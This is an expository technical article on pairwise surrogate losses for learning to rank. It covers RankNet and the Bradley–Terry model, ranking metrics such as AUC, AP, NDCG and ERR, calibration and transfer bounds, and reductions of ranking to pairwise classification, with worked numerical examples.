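# Consistency of pairwise surrogate losses in learning to rank

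## What does learning to rank from comparisons mean?

Learning to rank is the part of machine learning concerned with putting items in order. In web search, the standard case, the engine fetches a set of documents for a query and a trained model ranks them. *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009), a survey of the field, lists other uses, including product rating, spam filtering and collaborative filtering (recommending things to people based on what similar people liked). Chatbot developers now use the same methods to train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, with the prompt as the query and the candidate answers as the items.

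Nearly all of these systems use a scoring function, which takes the query and one item and returns a number. The system ranks the items by sorting their scores from high to low. A model could instead take in two items at once and output the better one, but Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, decided against this because evaluating a model on pairs would be too slow for many applications. A list of 1,000 documents needs 1,000 scores but contains 499,500 pairs. Because the system sorts the scores, only their order affects the ranking, so adding ten to every score for a query leaves the ranking unchanged.

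The training data may be grades ("excellent", "fair", "bad"), clicks, or statements that one item beats another. Liu divides the training methods by how many items enter the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, at one time. A pointwise method fits each item's score separately, for instance by regression on a judge's grade, so the other documents on the list don't affect that item's loss. A pairwise method takes two items from the same query, one of which should rank above the other, and its loss depends on the difference between their scores. These pairs can come from direct comparisons or from grades, since any two documents with different grades make a pair. A listwise method computes a single loss from the scores of all the query's items. As Bruch, Wang and colleagues describe it in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, ListNet turns the scores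 into a probability distribution over the documents and compares it with a distribution built from the labels.

### RankNet and the Bradley–Terry model

The best-known pairwise loss comes from RankNet, a neural network that Burges and colleagues trained at Microsoft on 11,336 queries from a commercial search engine. Call the scores of two documents s_i and s_j. RankNet converts their difference into a probability that document i belongs above document j:

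P_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and a target probability T_ij taken from the data:

C = −T_ij log P_ij − (1 − T_ij) log(1 − P_ij)

If the data simply put i above j, the target is 1, the last term vanishes, and the loss becomes

C = log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

This is the pairwise logistic loss. When the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If i leads by 2 points, it falls to 0.13, and if i trails by 2 points, it rises to 2.13. Because the loss is above zero even for a correctly ordered pair, training keeps pushing the two scores apart. For a badly ordered pair, the loss grows roughly linearly with the score difference, and Burges and colleagues expected this to make it more robust to wrong labels than a squared error. The target can also lie between 0 and 1. If seven judges in ten prefer i, a target of 0.7 puts the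 minimum at a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A target of one half, for a tie, puts it at zero.

The formula for P_ij is much older than RankNet. In 1952 the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a positive strength p_i, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as p_i = exp(s_i) and divide top and bottom by exp(s_i):

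P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. If the comparisons are independent, their joint probability is a product, so its negative logarithm is a sum. Each comparison in which i beat j adds −log P(i beats j), which is log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))). RankNet's loss is therefore the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model, except that a network computes each item's score from its features, whereas the original model fits a separate number for each item.

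The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds of people preferring one item to another multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at each step, so the odds of A beating C must be 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. Real judges may not follow this pattern. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which they would. Every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the larger total, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If that difference is Gaussian instead, the result is a different formula, the Thurstone model of 1927.

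Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the good ones, also use this loss. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method. The developer adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs one number at the end of a response, feeds it two responses to the same prompt, and minimizes log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r_chosen is the score of the response that the annotator preferred. This is RankNet's formula in different notation, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward models trained on pairwise preferences. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), those preferences usually come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores,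 adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes no predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that a raw reward should not be read as an absolute measure of quality.

Other methods trained on pairs before RankNet. The Ranking SVM, which Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2017) credits to Herbrich and colleagues and to Joachims, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)). In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims wanted to learn from clicks in search engine logs because expert relevance judgments were expensive. RankBoost (Freund and colleagues, 2003) uses the exponential loss exp(−(s_i − s_j)).

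| Lead of the preferred item, s_i − s_j | Logistic (RankNet) | Hinge (Ranking SVM) | Exponential (RankBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3 | 7.39 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.14 |

All three are convex functions of the scores, so a descent method that works on the scores directly cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They differ mainly in how fast the loss on a wrongly ordered pair grows with the gap between its scores. This difference doesn't matter for much of the theory. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) covers all three with one general form, a sum over the observed preferences of a weight times φ(s_i − s_j), where φ is any non-increasing function.

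### Measuring a ranking

Users see a ranked list, not these losses, and researchers have several ways to grade that list. For example, a list of four documents might have the labels relevant, not relevant, relevant, not relevant, from top to bottom.

Pairwise disagreement is the total weight of the observed preferences that the ranking violates. If every relevant document should rank above every irrelevant one, the four documents give four preferences. The list violates one of them, because the irrelevant document in second place is above the relevant one in third. If each preference has weight 1, the pairwise disagreement is 1.

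For items with just two labels, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item scores above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Here that is the fraction of pairs in order, three out of four, so the AUC is 0.75.

Neither number depends on where in the list a mistake happens, though people searching the web mostly look at the top. Average precision (AP) does depend on position. For each relevant document, we compute the share of documents at or above it that are relevant, and AP is the average of these shares. In the example, the shares are 1/1 at the first place and 2/3 at the third, so AP is 0.833. The mean of AP over many queries is called mean average precision (MAP).

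Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) can handle grades as well as yes-or-no labels. Each document with grade l contributes (2^l − 1)/log2(1 + position), and DCG is the sum of these contributions. Relevant documents here have grade 1 and the others grade 0, so the list, with relevant documents in first and third place, has a DCG of 1/log2(2) + 1/log2(4) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible order would put both relevant documents first, for a DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. Normalized DCG (NDCG) is the list's DCG divided by the best possible DCG, which is 1.5/1.631 = 0.920. Practitioners often sum only over the top results, and write NDCG@10 when they use the first ten.

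Chapelle, Metzler and colleagues introduced expected reciprocal rank (ERR) in *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009). They criticized DCG for giving a document in a given position the same credit whatever is ranked above it. ERR instead assumes that a reader goes down the list and stops at the first satisfying document. A document with grade l satisfies the reader with probability (2^l − 1)/2^m, where m is the highest grade on the scale, and ERR is the expected value of one divided by the stopping position. With labels 0 and 1, a relevant document satisfies the reader half the time and an irrelevant one never does. If only the first and third documents are relevant, the first contributes 1/2 and the third contributes 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, where the middle factor is the probability that the reader is still looking. The total is 0.583.

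Two worse lists show the effect of position. One has the relevant documents in places 1 and 4, and the other has them in places 2 and 3. Both have two of the four pairs out of order, so both have an AUC of 0.5. But the first list, which has a relevant document on top, has an AP of 0.75 and an NDCG of 0.877, while the second has an AP of 0.583 and an NDCG of 0.693.

### Why training needs a stand-in

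People train on the logistic loss even when they want to improve AP or NDCG because gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can't optimize those measures directly. Gradient descent works out how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Ranking measures provide no such direction because their slope is either zero or undefined.

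Suppose the four documents have scores 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Raising the third document's score from 1.0 to 1.4 is an improvement, because it brings a relevant document closer to the irrelevant one above it. The order doesn't change, though, so AUC, AP, ERR and NDCG stay the same. Once the score passes 1.5, the two documents swap and AP jumps from 0.833 to 1. As functions of the scores, these measures are step functions, with zero slope on each step and undefined slope at each jump. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes them as "everywhere either discontinuous or flat". RankNet's loss, summed over the same four pairs, falls from 2.12 to 1.76 when the score rises from 1.0 to 1.4, so gradient descent has a direction to follow.

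A loss used in this way is a surrogate loss, an easily minimized function that replaces the error of interest during training. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, call the surrogate the "optimization" cost and the error of interest the "target" cost, and warn that a large mismatch between them is very likely to hurt accuracy. In their RankNet experiments they still used a target measure, NDCG, to choose the final network. They computed it on held-out queries after every pass through the training data and kept the version that scored highest.

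### The correct ranking when labels are noisy

When labels are known with certainty, the correct ranking puts relevant items before irrelevant ones and higher grades before lower ones, which optimizes every measure described above. But labels can vary, because two people who type the same query may want different things, and two annotators may disagree about the same pair of answers. Theorists therefore treat the labels for a query as random and define the correct ranking as the one with the best expected value of a chosen measure. If 70% of annotators prefer answer i to answer j, putting i first contradicts 30% of the judgments instead of 70%, so i should go first when the measure is pairwise disagreement.

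With three items, the answer can depend on the measure. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, use a small family of distributions in which either items 1 and 2 are both relevant or item 3 alone is. As an illustration, imagine the query "mercury", with pages 1 and 2 about the planet and page 3 about the metal, and let 60% of searchers mean the planet and 40% the metal. Pages 1 and 2 are interchangeable, which leaves three orders to compare. Working out the expected measures gives:

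| Order | AUC | AP | ERR | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | **0.600** | 0.733 | 0.442 | **1.179** | 0.800 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.500 | 0.700 | **0.450** | 1.152 | 0.804 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.400 | **0.750** | 0.400 | 1.079 | **0.816** |

Each of the three orders is best under some measure. DCG adds up gains, so its best order sorts the pages by expected gain. This puts the planet pages first, since each is relevant 60% of the time. ERR is highest with the metal page second, because a second planet page helps only people whom the first may already have satisfied.

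Expected AP is highest with the metal page on top, even though most searchers do not want it. Moving that page from the bottom to the top raises AP from 1/3 to 1 for the 40% who want the metal, an expected gain of 0.267. It lowers AP from 1 to 0.583 for the other 60%, an expected loss of 0.250. A searcher with only one relevant page has more to gain from its position, and this narrowly outweighs the larger number of searchers who want the other pages. Something similar happens with NDCG, which differs from DCG only in dividing by the best possible total. That division is enough to reverse the order. A surrogate loss is called consistent if it leads to the correct ranking with unlimited data, so consistency always depends on the measure used.

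## When does minimizing an easier loss minimize the real error?

Statisticians first answered this question for binary classification, where the task is to predict a yes-or-no label. Ranking researchers later adapted their method. Comparing two items is also a yes-or-no prediction (did i beat j?), with the difference s_i − s_j as the score.

A spam filter is an example of binary classification. It takes an email x, whose label Y is +1 for spam and −1 for anything else, computes a score f(x), and predicts spam if the score is positive. The risk R(f) is the filter's expected error, which here is the probability that it predicts the wrong label. Some errors are unavoidable because people can disagree about whether the same email is spam. Let η(x) be the probability that email x is spam. The best possible rule predicts +1 when η(x) is above 1/2 and −1 when it is below, and its risk, R*, is the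 lowest that any rule can reach. The excess risk of f is R(f) − R*.

Training minimizes a surrogate loss φ(Y·f(X)) instead, where the margin Y·f(X) is positive when the filter classifies the email correctly. The surrogate risk R_φ(f) is the expected surrogate loss, and R_φ* is its lowest possible value. The surrogate is consistent if, for every distribution of emails and labels, the risk of any sequence of filters approaches R* whenever its surrogate risk approaches R_φ*.

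If f can be any function, its score for one email doesn't constrain its score for another, so minimizing the overall expected loss amounts to minimizing it separately for each email. This reduces the problem to a single input and a single number, η, so we don't have to check every distribution and every sequence one by one, which would be impossible.

### Calibration

For an input with label probability η, a score of s has the expected loss

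C(s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s)

For the logistic loss φ(v) = log(1 + exp(−v)), with natural logarithms and η = 0.7, the expected loss is lowest at a score of about 0.85, as with RankNet's target of 0.7, and its value there is 0.611. Scores of zero or below do not predict the more likely label, and the lowest expected loss among them is 0.693, at zero. A filter that gets this input wrong therefore has an expected loss at least 0.082 above the minimum.

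Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2. Here H(η) is the lowest value of C(s) over all scores s, and H⁻(η) is the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign.

They proved that a convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. To see why this condition is sufficient, note that the slope of the expected loss C at s = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so raising the score a little above zero lowers the expected loss, and by convexity no score at or below zero can do as well. The logistic loss has a slope of −1/2 at zero, and the hinge and exponential losses have a slope of −1, so all three are classification-calibrated. The hinge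 loss has a corner at 1, but it is still differentiable at zero.

A strictly convex, decreasing loss can still fail if it has a corner at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example φ(v) = exp(−2v) for v ≤ 0 and exp(−v) for v > 0, whose slope is −2 just to the left of zero and −1 just to the right. With η = 0.6, raising the score from zero changes the expected loss at a rate of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, and lowering the score also increases the loss. The best score is exactly zero for every η between 1/3 and 2/3, so in that range the score doesn't show which label is more likely.

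### From excess loss to excess error

Consistency guarantees that the real error approaches its minimum as the surrogate loss approaches its own. In practice the surrogate loss ends up slightly above its minimum, so it matters how far above its minimum the real error can then be. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) proved a bound for a range of convex losses. Bartlett and colleagues then found the tightest possible bound for any nonnegative loss. Their argument has three steps.

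1. Filter f has excess error only on inputs where it predicts the less likely label. On such an input it is wrong with probability max(η, 1 − η) when it could have been wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), a difference of |2η − 1|. So R(f) − R* is the average of |2η(X) − 1| over inputs, counting zero wherever f predicts the more likely label.
2. On each of those inputs, the score has the wrong sign or is zero, so the surrogate loss is at least H⁻(η) − H(η) above its minimum. Call this amount ψ(θ), where θ = |2η − 1|. For a convex calibrated loss, the best wrong score is always zero, which gives ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).
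3. For a convex loss, ψ is itself convex, and ψ(0) = 0. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Applying ψ to the average in step 1 therefore gives at most the average of the amounts in step 2, which is at most the excess surrogate risk.

The result is

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

If the loss isn't convex, ψ may not be either, and Bartlett and colleagues replace it with the largest convex function that lies below it. The function ψ translates excess loss into excess error, so "transfer function" is a fair name for it. Writing Δ for the excess surrogate risk, the four standard losses give:

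| Loss φ(v) | Transfer function ψ(θ) | Excess error is at most | When Δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − v) | θ | Δ | 0.02 |
| Squared, (1 − v)² | θ² | √Δ | 0.14 |
| Exponential, exp(−v) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | √(2Δ) | 0.20 |
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−v)) | ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] | √(2Δ) | 0.20 |

For the last two losses, the third column uses the simpler inequality ψ(θ) ≥ θ²/2, which follows from Zhang's constants and is nearly tight when θ is small.

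An excess logistic loss of 0.02 can correspond to an excess error of 20 percentage points. Suppose there is only one input, which is spam with probability η = 0.6. The best score is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, with an expected loss of 0.673. A filter that outputs zero has an expected loss of 0.693, only 3% higher. If the filter treats zero as "not spam", it is wrong 60% of the time, while the best filter is wrong 40% of the time.

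The square root also means that reducing the bound on the error by a factor of ten requires reducing the excess loss by a factor of a hundred. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, showed that convex losses made of straight pieces, such as the hinge, always have a linear bound, while sufficiently curved ones have a square-root bound. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs smooth convex losses that have a linear bound when a matching rule turns the scores into predictions, although many researchers had thought that every smooth convex loss was limited to a square-root bound.

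This doesn't make the hinge loss the better choice, because the losses are on different scales and an excess of 0.02 may be easier to reach with one than with another. The hinge loss also loses information about the probability. As Zhang points out, its best score is +1 whenever η is above 1/2, so an input that is spam 51% of the time gets the same score as one that is spam 99% of the time. With the logistic loss, the best score is the log-odds, which determines the probability.

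The bound also improves when the two labels are rarely close to equally likely. If the more likely label always has a probability of at least 80%, a refinement by Zhang shows that the excess error is at most Δ/0.3 for the logistic loss. For an excess loss of 0.02, this lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.067.

### One score per item

The same bound holds for comparisons if the model can treat every pair as a separate input. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a method that trains a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. They show that the rate at which a predictor picks the response the annotator preferred is at most √(2Δ) below the best achievable rate. This holds for any function that takes a prompt and two responses as input.

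A ranking system can't choose the margin for each pair independently, because it gives each item one score and compares items by subtracting. For any three items, the differences must sum to zero: (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The correct order is A, B, C, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first two win rates imply that A beats C 69% of the time, so no set of scores reproduces all three. If the data contain each pair equally often, the logistic loss is lowest when the scores of neighbouring items are 0.27 apart, which predicts win rates of 57% for A over B and B over C, and 63% for A over C.

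The order is right, but the average loss per comparison stays 0.0022 above what an unrestricted predictor could reach. With that gap, the bound allows an excess error of up to 0.066, although the true excess is zero. So a per-pair bound can be positive when the ranking has no excess error, and it can never shrink to zero when no set of scores fits the preferences. In some three-item cases, however, the compromise does reverse the correct order.

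Ranking m items involves m(m − 1)/2 pairs but only m − 1 independent score differences. With two items, there is one pair and one difference, so the classification theory applies unchanged. With ten items, nine differences determine the order of all 45 pairs. Changing one item's score to correct its order relative to another also shifts it relative to the other eight. Minimizing the surrogate loss trades off these changes by their effect on that loss, which need not match their effect on the ranking error.

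### Calibration for rankings

The definition for ranking therefore has to look at all the scores of a query together. Duchi and colleagues fix one query and its list of items, and let p be the probability distribution of the preferences that people might express about them. For a vector s of scores, one per item, let W(p, s) be the expected surrogate loss. Let A(p) be the set of score vectors that sort into a ranking with the lowest expected ranking loss. The surrogate is edge-consistent if, for every p,

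lowest W(p, s) over all s < lowest W(p, s) over all s outside A(p)

This is the same as the classification condition, except that "sorts into a wrong ranking" replaces "has the wrong sign". An "edge" is an arrow in a graph of preferences, pointing from the preferred item to the less preferred one.

The gap has to be strict because training only gets close to the minimum. Without it, there would be a sequence of badly ordered score vectors whose expected loss approached the minimum. Duchi and colleagues proved that edge-consistency is equivalent to consistency for continuous surrogates that are bounded below and lists of limited length. With an edge-consistent surrogate, the ranking risk then approaches its minimum whenever the surrogate risk does.

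For the "mercury" query, 60% of searchers want the two planet pages and 40% want the metal page. Each searcher supplies two preferences, so the expected logistic loss is a sum over two pairs, each planet page against the metal page. The loss is lowest, at 1.346, when both planet pages score 0.405 higher than the metal page. That order is correct if the measure is pairwise disagreement. Any score vector in which the metal page ties or beats a planet page has a loss of at least 1.366, which is 0.020 above the minimum. If the measure is average precision, however, the correct order has the metal page on top, so the vector with the lowest loss is outside A(p). This one distribution shows that the pairwise logistic loss is not edge-consistent for average precision.

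Ranking also has a transfer function, which maps each ε to the smallest excess surrogate loss among all distributions and score vectors whose excess ranking loss is at least ε. The surrogate is consistent if this function is positive for every ε above zero. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) give the same construction for general prediction tasks and trace it to Tong Zhang and Ingo Steinwart (2007).

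The worst case is harder to compute in ranking than in classification. In classification, finding it means searching over one probability and one score, and for convex losses there is a closed formula. In ranking, the search covers every possible distribution of preference graphs. Duchi and colleagues bound the number of graphs on m items by 3 to the power m(m − 1)/2, which is about 3 × 10²¹ for ten items. They used the definition mainly to determine which losses satisfy it, and left the rates for later work.

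### What consistency ignores

A consistent loss can still produce a bad ranking in real training, because the definition of consistency assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and an optimizer that reaches the minimum.

In the simplest analysis, the bound on the excess loss due to limited data shrinks like 1/√n with n training examples. For the logistic loss, the transfer bound takes the square root of this, so the bound on the excess error shrinks like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Bartlett and colleagues derived faster rates for strictly convex losses when few examples are nearly equally likely to have either label.

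Zhang's analysis covers the other two problems. Let ε₁ be the excess loss of the best model in the class, and ε₂ the additional loss from imperfect optimization. For the logistic loss, the excess error is then at most √(2(ε₁ + ε₂)). More training can reduce ε₂, but reducing ε₁ requires changing the model class. Changing the class may not be enough if the model gives each item a single score, because Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot remove the part of the loss that comes from preferences that fit no set of scores.

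When the class of models is very limited, minimizing a consistent loss can select the worse of two models even with unlimited data. Zhang's example is a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time and two models, one that gives heads a probability of 1 and one that gives it 0.1. The first predicts the toss correctly 99.9% of the time and the second only 0.1% of the time. But the first gives tails a probability of zero, so its logistic loss becomes infinite once the coin lands tails, and training chooses the second.

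Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, also criticize consistency for holding only in the limit and only for the class of all measurable functions, which no one uses in practice. Their H-consistency bounds instead apply to the specific class of models being trained.

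## Can ranking be reduced to classifying pairs?

Score differences are additive, so a model that gives each item one score can't order each pair independently. Another approach drops the scores. First, training produces a binary classifier that takes two items and predicts which should come first. Then an algorithm runs the classifier on pairs from a new list and turns its predictions into an order. Ailon and Mohri (2010), in *Preference-based learning to rank*, call this the preference-based setting, as opposed to the score-based setting of RankBoost and the Ranking SVM.

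The classifier's predictions can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The second stage then has to reverse some of these predictions to produce a ranking, which may reduce accuracy. Sorting by scores never produces a cycle, but the classifier doesn't have to fit one consistent order of all possible items, because only the current list needs to be ordered.

Classifying items one at a time is simpler than classifying pairs, but it can produce a very bad ranking. Suppose a list of 100 documents has one relevant document, and a classifier labels all 100 irrelevant. Its error rate is only 1%, but all the documents tie, and if the tie-break puts the relevant one last, the AUC is 0. Balcan, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification* that in a list of n items, an excess error of r on single items can become an excess of nr in AUC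 loss (one minus the AUC).

### Sorting by number of wins

Balcan and colleagues take every pair of one relevant and one irrelevant item from each training list and train a classifier to predict which item is relevant. To rank a new list, they use the classifier to compare every item with every other, then sort the items by number of wins.

They proved that if the classifier's excess error on these mixed pairs is r, the excess AUC loss is at most 2r, for any distribution of lists and labels and any list length. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 25% of pairs and noise makes a 20% error rate unavoidable, its excess error is 5 percentage points, so the ranking's AUC is at most 10 percentage points below the best achievable.

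The proof starts with the cost of one misordered pair. Fix a list, let y_i be 1 if item i is relevant and 0 otherwise, and let M be the number of mixed pairs. The AUC loss charges 1/M for each mixed pair in the wrong order. Placing j above i instead of i above j therefore changes the expected loss by

E[(y_i − y_j)/M] = v_i − v_j, where v_i = E[y_i/M]

So the best order sorts the items by v, and the excess loss from a misordered pair is the sum of the gaps in v between neighbours from one item to the other in that order. If the best order is 1, 2, 3, putting 3 above 1 gives an excess loss of (v_1 − v_2) + (v_2 − v_3).

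A cut at any gap in the best order divides the items into winners above it and losers below it. The gap adds to the ranking's excess loss once for each winner–loser pair that the ranking orders wrongly, and to the classifier's excess error once for each one that the classifier gets wrong. It is therefore enough to show that, at every cut, the ranking makes at most twice as many winner–loser mistakes as the classifier.

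The comparisons among L losers give them L(L − 1)/2 wins in total, and any further wins must come from beating winners, which are classifier mistakes. Balcan and colleagues show that f mistakes can leave the loser's win count equal to or above the winner's in at most 2f pairs. They prove this by transforming any set of win counts into one with at most three distinct values, for which they check the inequality directly.

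The factor of 2 can occur. Suppose a classifier predicts that each of five items beats two others, when two of the items are actually winners and three are losers. The losers have six predicted wins, three of them against each other, so the other three are mistakes. All five items tie on wins, and if the ties break badly, the ranking gets all six winner–loser pairs wrong.

### QuickSort and randomness

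Ailon and Mohri replaced the win count with QuickSort, a standard sorting algorithm. It picks one item at random as the pivot, puts every item that beats the pivot before it and every other item after it, and then sorts each side the same way. If the classifier gives a probability that an item beats the pivot instead of a yes or no, the algorithm puts the item before the pivot with that probability.

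Textbook analyses of QuickSort assume that comparisons never form cycles. In the three-item cycle above, let A be the only relevant item, so that the classifier gets one of the two mixed pairs wrong (C ahead of A). The result depends on the pivot:

| Pivot | Resulting order | Mixed pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, A, B | 1 |
| B | A, B, C | 0 |
| C | B, C, A | 2 |

Each pivot is equally likely, so on average QuickSort makes one mistake, the same as the classifier. Ailon and Mohri proved that for any list with two labels, QuickSort's expected AUC loss equals the classifier's loss on the mixed pairs. They also proved that the expected excess AUC loss is at most r, which improves the factor from 2 to 1.

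QuickSort also needs fewer comparisons than counting wins. For a list of 100 items, counting wins takes 4,950 comparisons, while QuickSort averages about 650 if there are no cycles. Ailon and Mohri showed that QuickSort's expected number of comparisons grows in proportion to n log n even with cycles, and that finding only the top k items takes on the order of n + k log k.

No deterministic method can achieve a factor below 2. In a three-item cycle, every item has one win and one loss, and a deterministic method always puts the same item last. If that item is the only relevant one, the method gets both mixed pairs wrong, while the classifier gets only one wrong. QuickSort avoids this because each item is equally likely to come last.

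Randomness matters most when the classifier is mediocre. In Ailon and Mohri's example, the classifier is wrong on 25% of pairs and there is almost no noise. Sorting by wins then guarantees only that at most 50% of pairs are misordered, which is no better than a random order. QuickSort guarantees at most 25% on average, although a single run can reach 50%.

A classifier with excess logistic loss Δ has excess classification error of at most √(2Δ). By these results, the excess AUC loss is then at most √(2Δ) with QuickSort and 2√(2Δ) with win counting. The two-stage method is therefore consistent for AUC if the classifier can be any function of the two items and their list. Consistency needs a separate proof when the model is trained to give each item a single score.

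### The order with the fewest upsets

Another way to break cycles is to choose the order that contradicts the fewest of the classifier's answers. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006), in *How to rank with few errors*, describe this as ranking chess players after everyone has played everyone, with as few upsets (wins by the lower-ranked player) as possible. If each game is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, the minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of arrows whose reversal removes every cycle, and its size is the lowest possible number of upsets.

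Finding the order with the fewest upsets is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Lawler and Karp proved this for graphs in which some pairs have no arrow. Proofs for complete tournaments replace each item with a large group of copies and fill in the missing arrows so evenly that every order violates about half of them. These added arrows contribute nearly the same number of upsets to every order, so solving the tournament also solves the original graph. Ailon, Charikar and Newman filled in the arrows at random, which proved hardness only under randomized reductions. *Ranking tournaments* (Alon) and *The minimum feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments* (Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo) removed the need for randomness. The hardness also limits what convex losses can achieve for pairwise disagreement.

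For AUC, however, solving this problem would not improve the guarantee. The order closest to the classifier's answers is at least as close to them as the true order is, so it is at most twice as far from the true order as those answers are. Win counting also guarantees a factor of 2, without solving a hard problem.

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave a polynomial-time method that gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum number of upsets. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra showed in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that win counting produces at most five times the minimum. But few upsets do not guarantee a good AUC. If the classifier is right on every mixed pair and its only cycles are among the relevant items, win counting makes no mistakes on mixed pairs. Balcan and colleagues note that an order with only approximately the fewest upsets can still put an irrelevant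 item above a relevant one, because the total also includes harmless upsets between relevant items.

Cohen, Schapire and Singer had already studied the two-stage method and a greedy algorithm based on wins in 1999. They measured the share of pairs on which the final order disagrees with the classifier's answers, rather than with the true labels, and proved that the greedy algorithm's share is at most 1/2 plus half the lowest possible share. If the answers contain no cycles, the lowest possible share is zero, but this bound still allows disagreement on half the pairs. Ailon and Mohri's bound on QuickSort's average share is three times the lowest possible share, so it is zero in that case.

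### Conditions on the guarantees

The bounds on excess error require the classifier to see the whole list as well as the two items. Suppose page 1 should come above page 2 when the rest of the list is about astronomy, and below it when the rest is about chemistry. A classifier that sees only the two pages must give the same answer both times. Even if it has no excess error relative to other classifiers that see only pairs, it can still order a list worse than the best ranking for that list.

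Balcan and colleagues therefore pass the whole list to the classifier, since the alternative is to assume that the correct order of two items doesn't depend on the others. Ailon and Mohri point out that this assumption isn't natural for AUC, because the weight of each pair depends on how many relevant and irrelevant items the list contains. In their reply to the journal's referees, Balcan and colleagues noted that the problem affects only the bounds on excess error. The bounds on total error hold without either condition.

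The guarantees are also more limited for rankings with more than two levels. Ailon and Mohri allow the correct answer to be a full ranking, with weights that can, for instance, count only pairs that include one of the true top k items. For this general case, they prove that QuickSort's expected loss is at most twice the classifier's loss, but they have no bound on its excess loss. If a classifier is wrong on 25% of pairs, the bound on QuickSort's expected loss is therefore 50%, even if 20 of those 25 percentage points are unavoidable noise.

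Suppose 40% of people rank three items A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the last 30% rank them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B (70%), B to C (70%) and C to A (60%). The best possible classifier predicts this cycle and has no excess loss. The best order is A, B, C, which contradicts an average of 1.2 of each person's three pairwise preferences. QuickSort returns this order only a third of the time, and its other two results contradict 1.4, so its overall average is 1.33. The ranking's excess loss is therefore positive while the classifier's is zero, so no constant multiple of the classifier's excess loss can bound the ranking's.

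This doesn't happen with relevance grades if the cost of misordering two items is the difference between their grades. The costs then add up along the best order, as they do for two labels, and Balcan and colleagues prove that the 2r bound still holds.

### Language models as pairwise judges

A language model can act as the classifier without training on the task. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) gave a model a query and two passages and asked which passage was more relevant. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted conflicting answers as a tie. They ranked the passages in three ways: counting wins over all pairs, running Heapsort (a standard sorting algorithm), and making ten passes through the list, swapping neighbours where the model disagreed with their order. On the TREC 2019 web search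 benchmark, the 20-billion-parameter model FLAN-UL2 reached an NDCG@10 of 72.4, 71.9 and 72.7 out of 100 with the three methods, respectively. The keyword search that supplied the passages scored 50.6.

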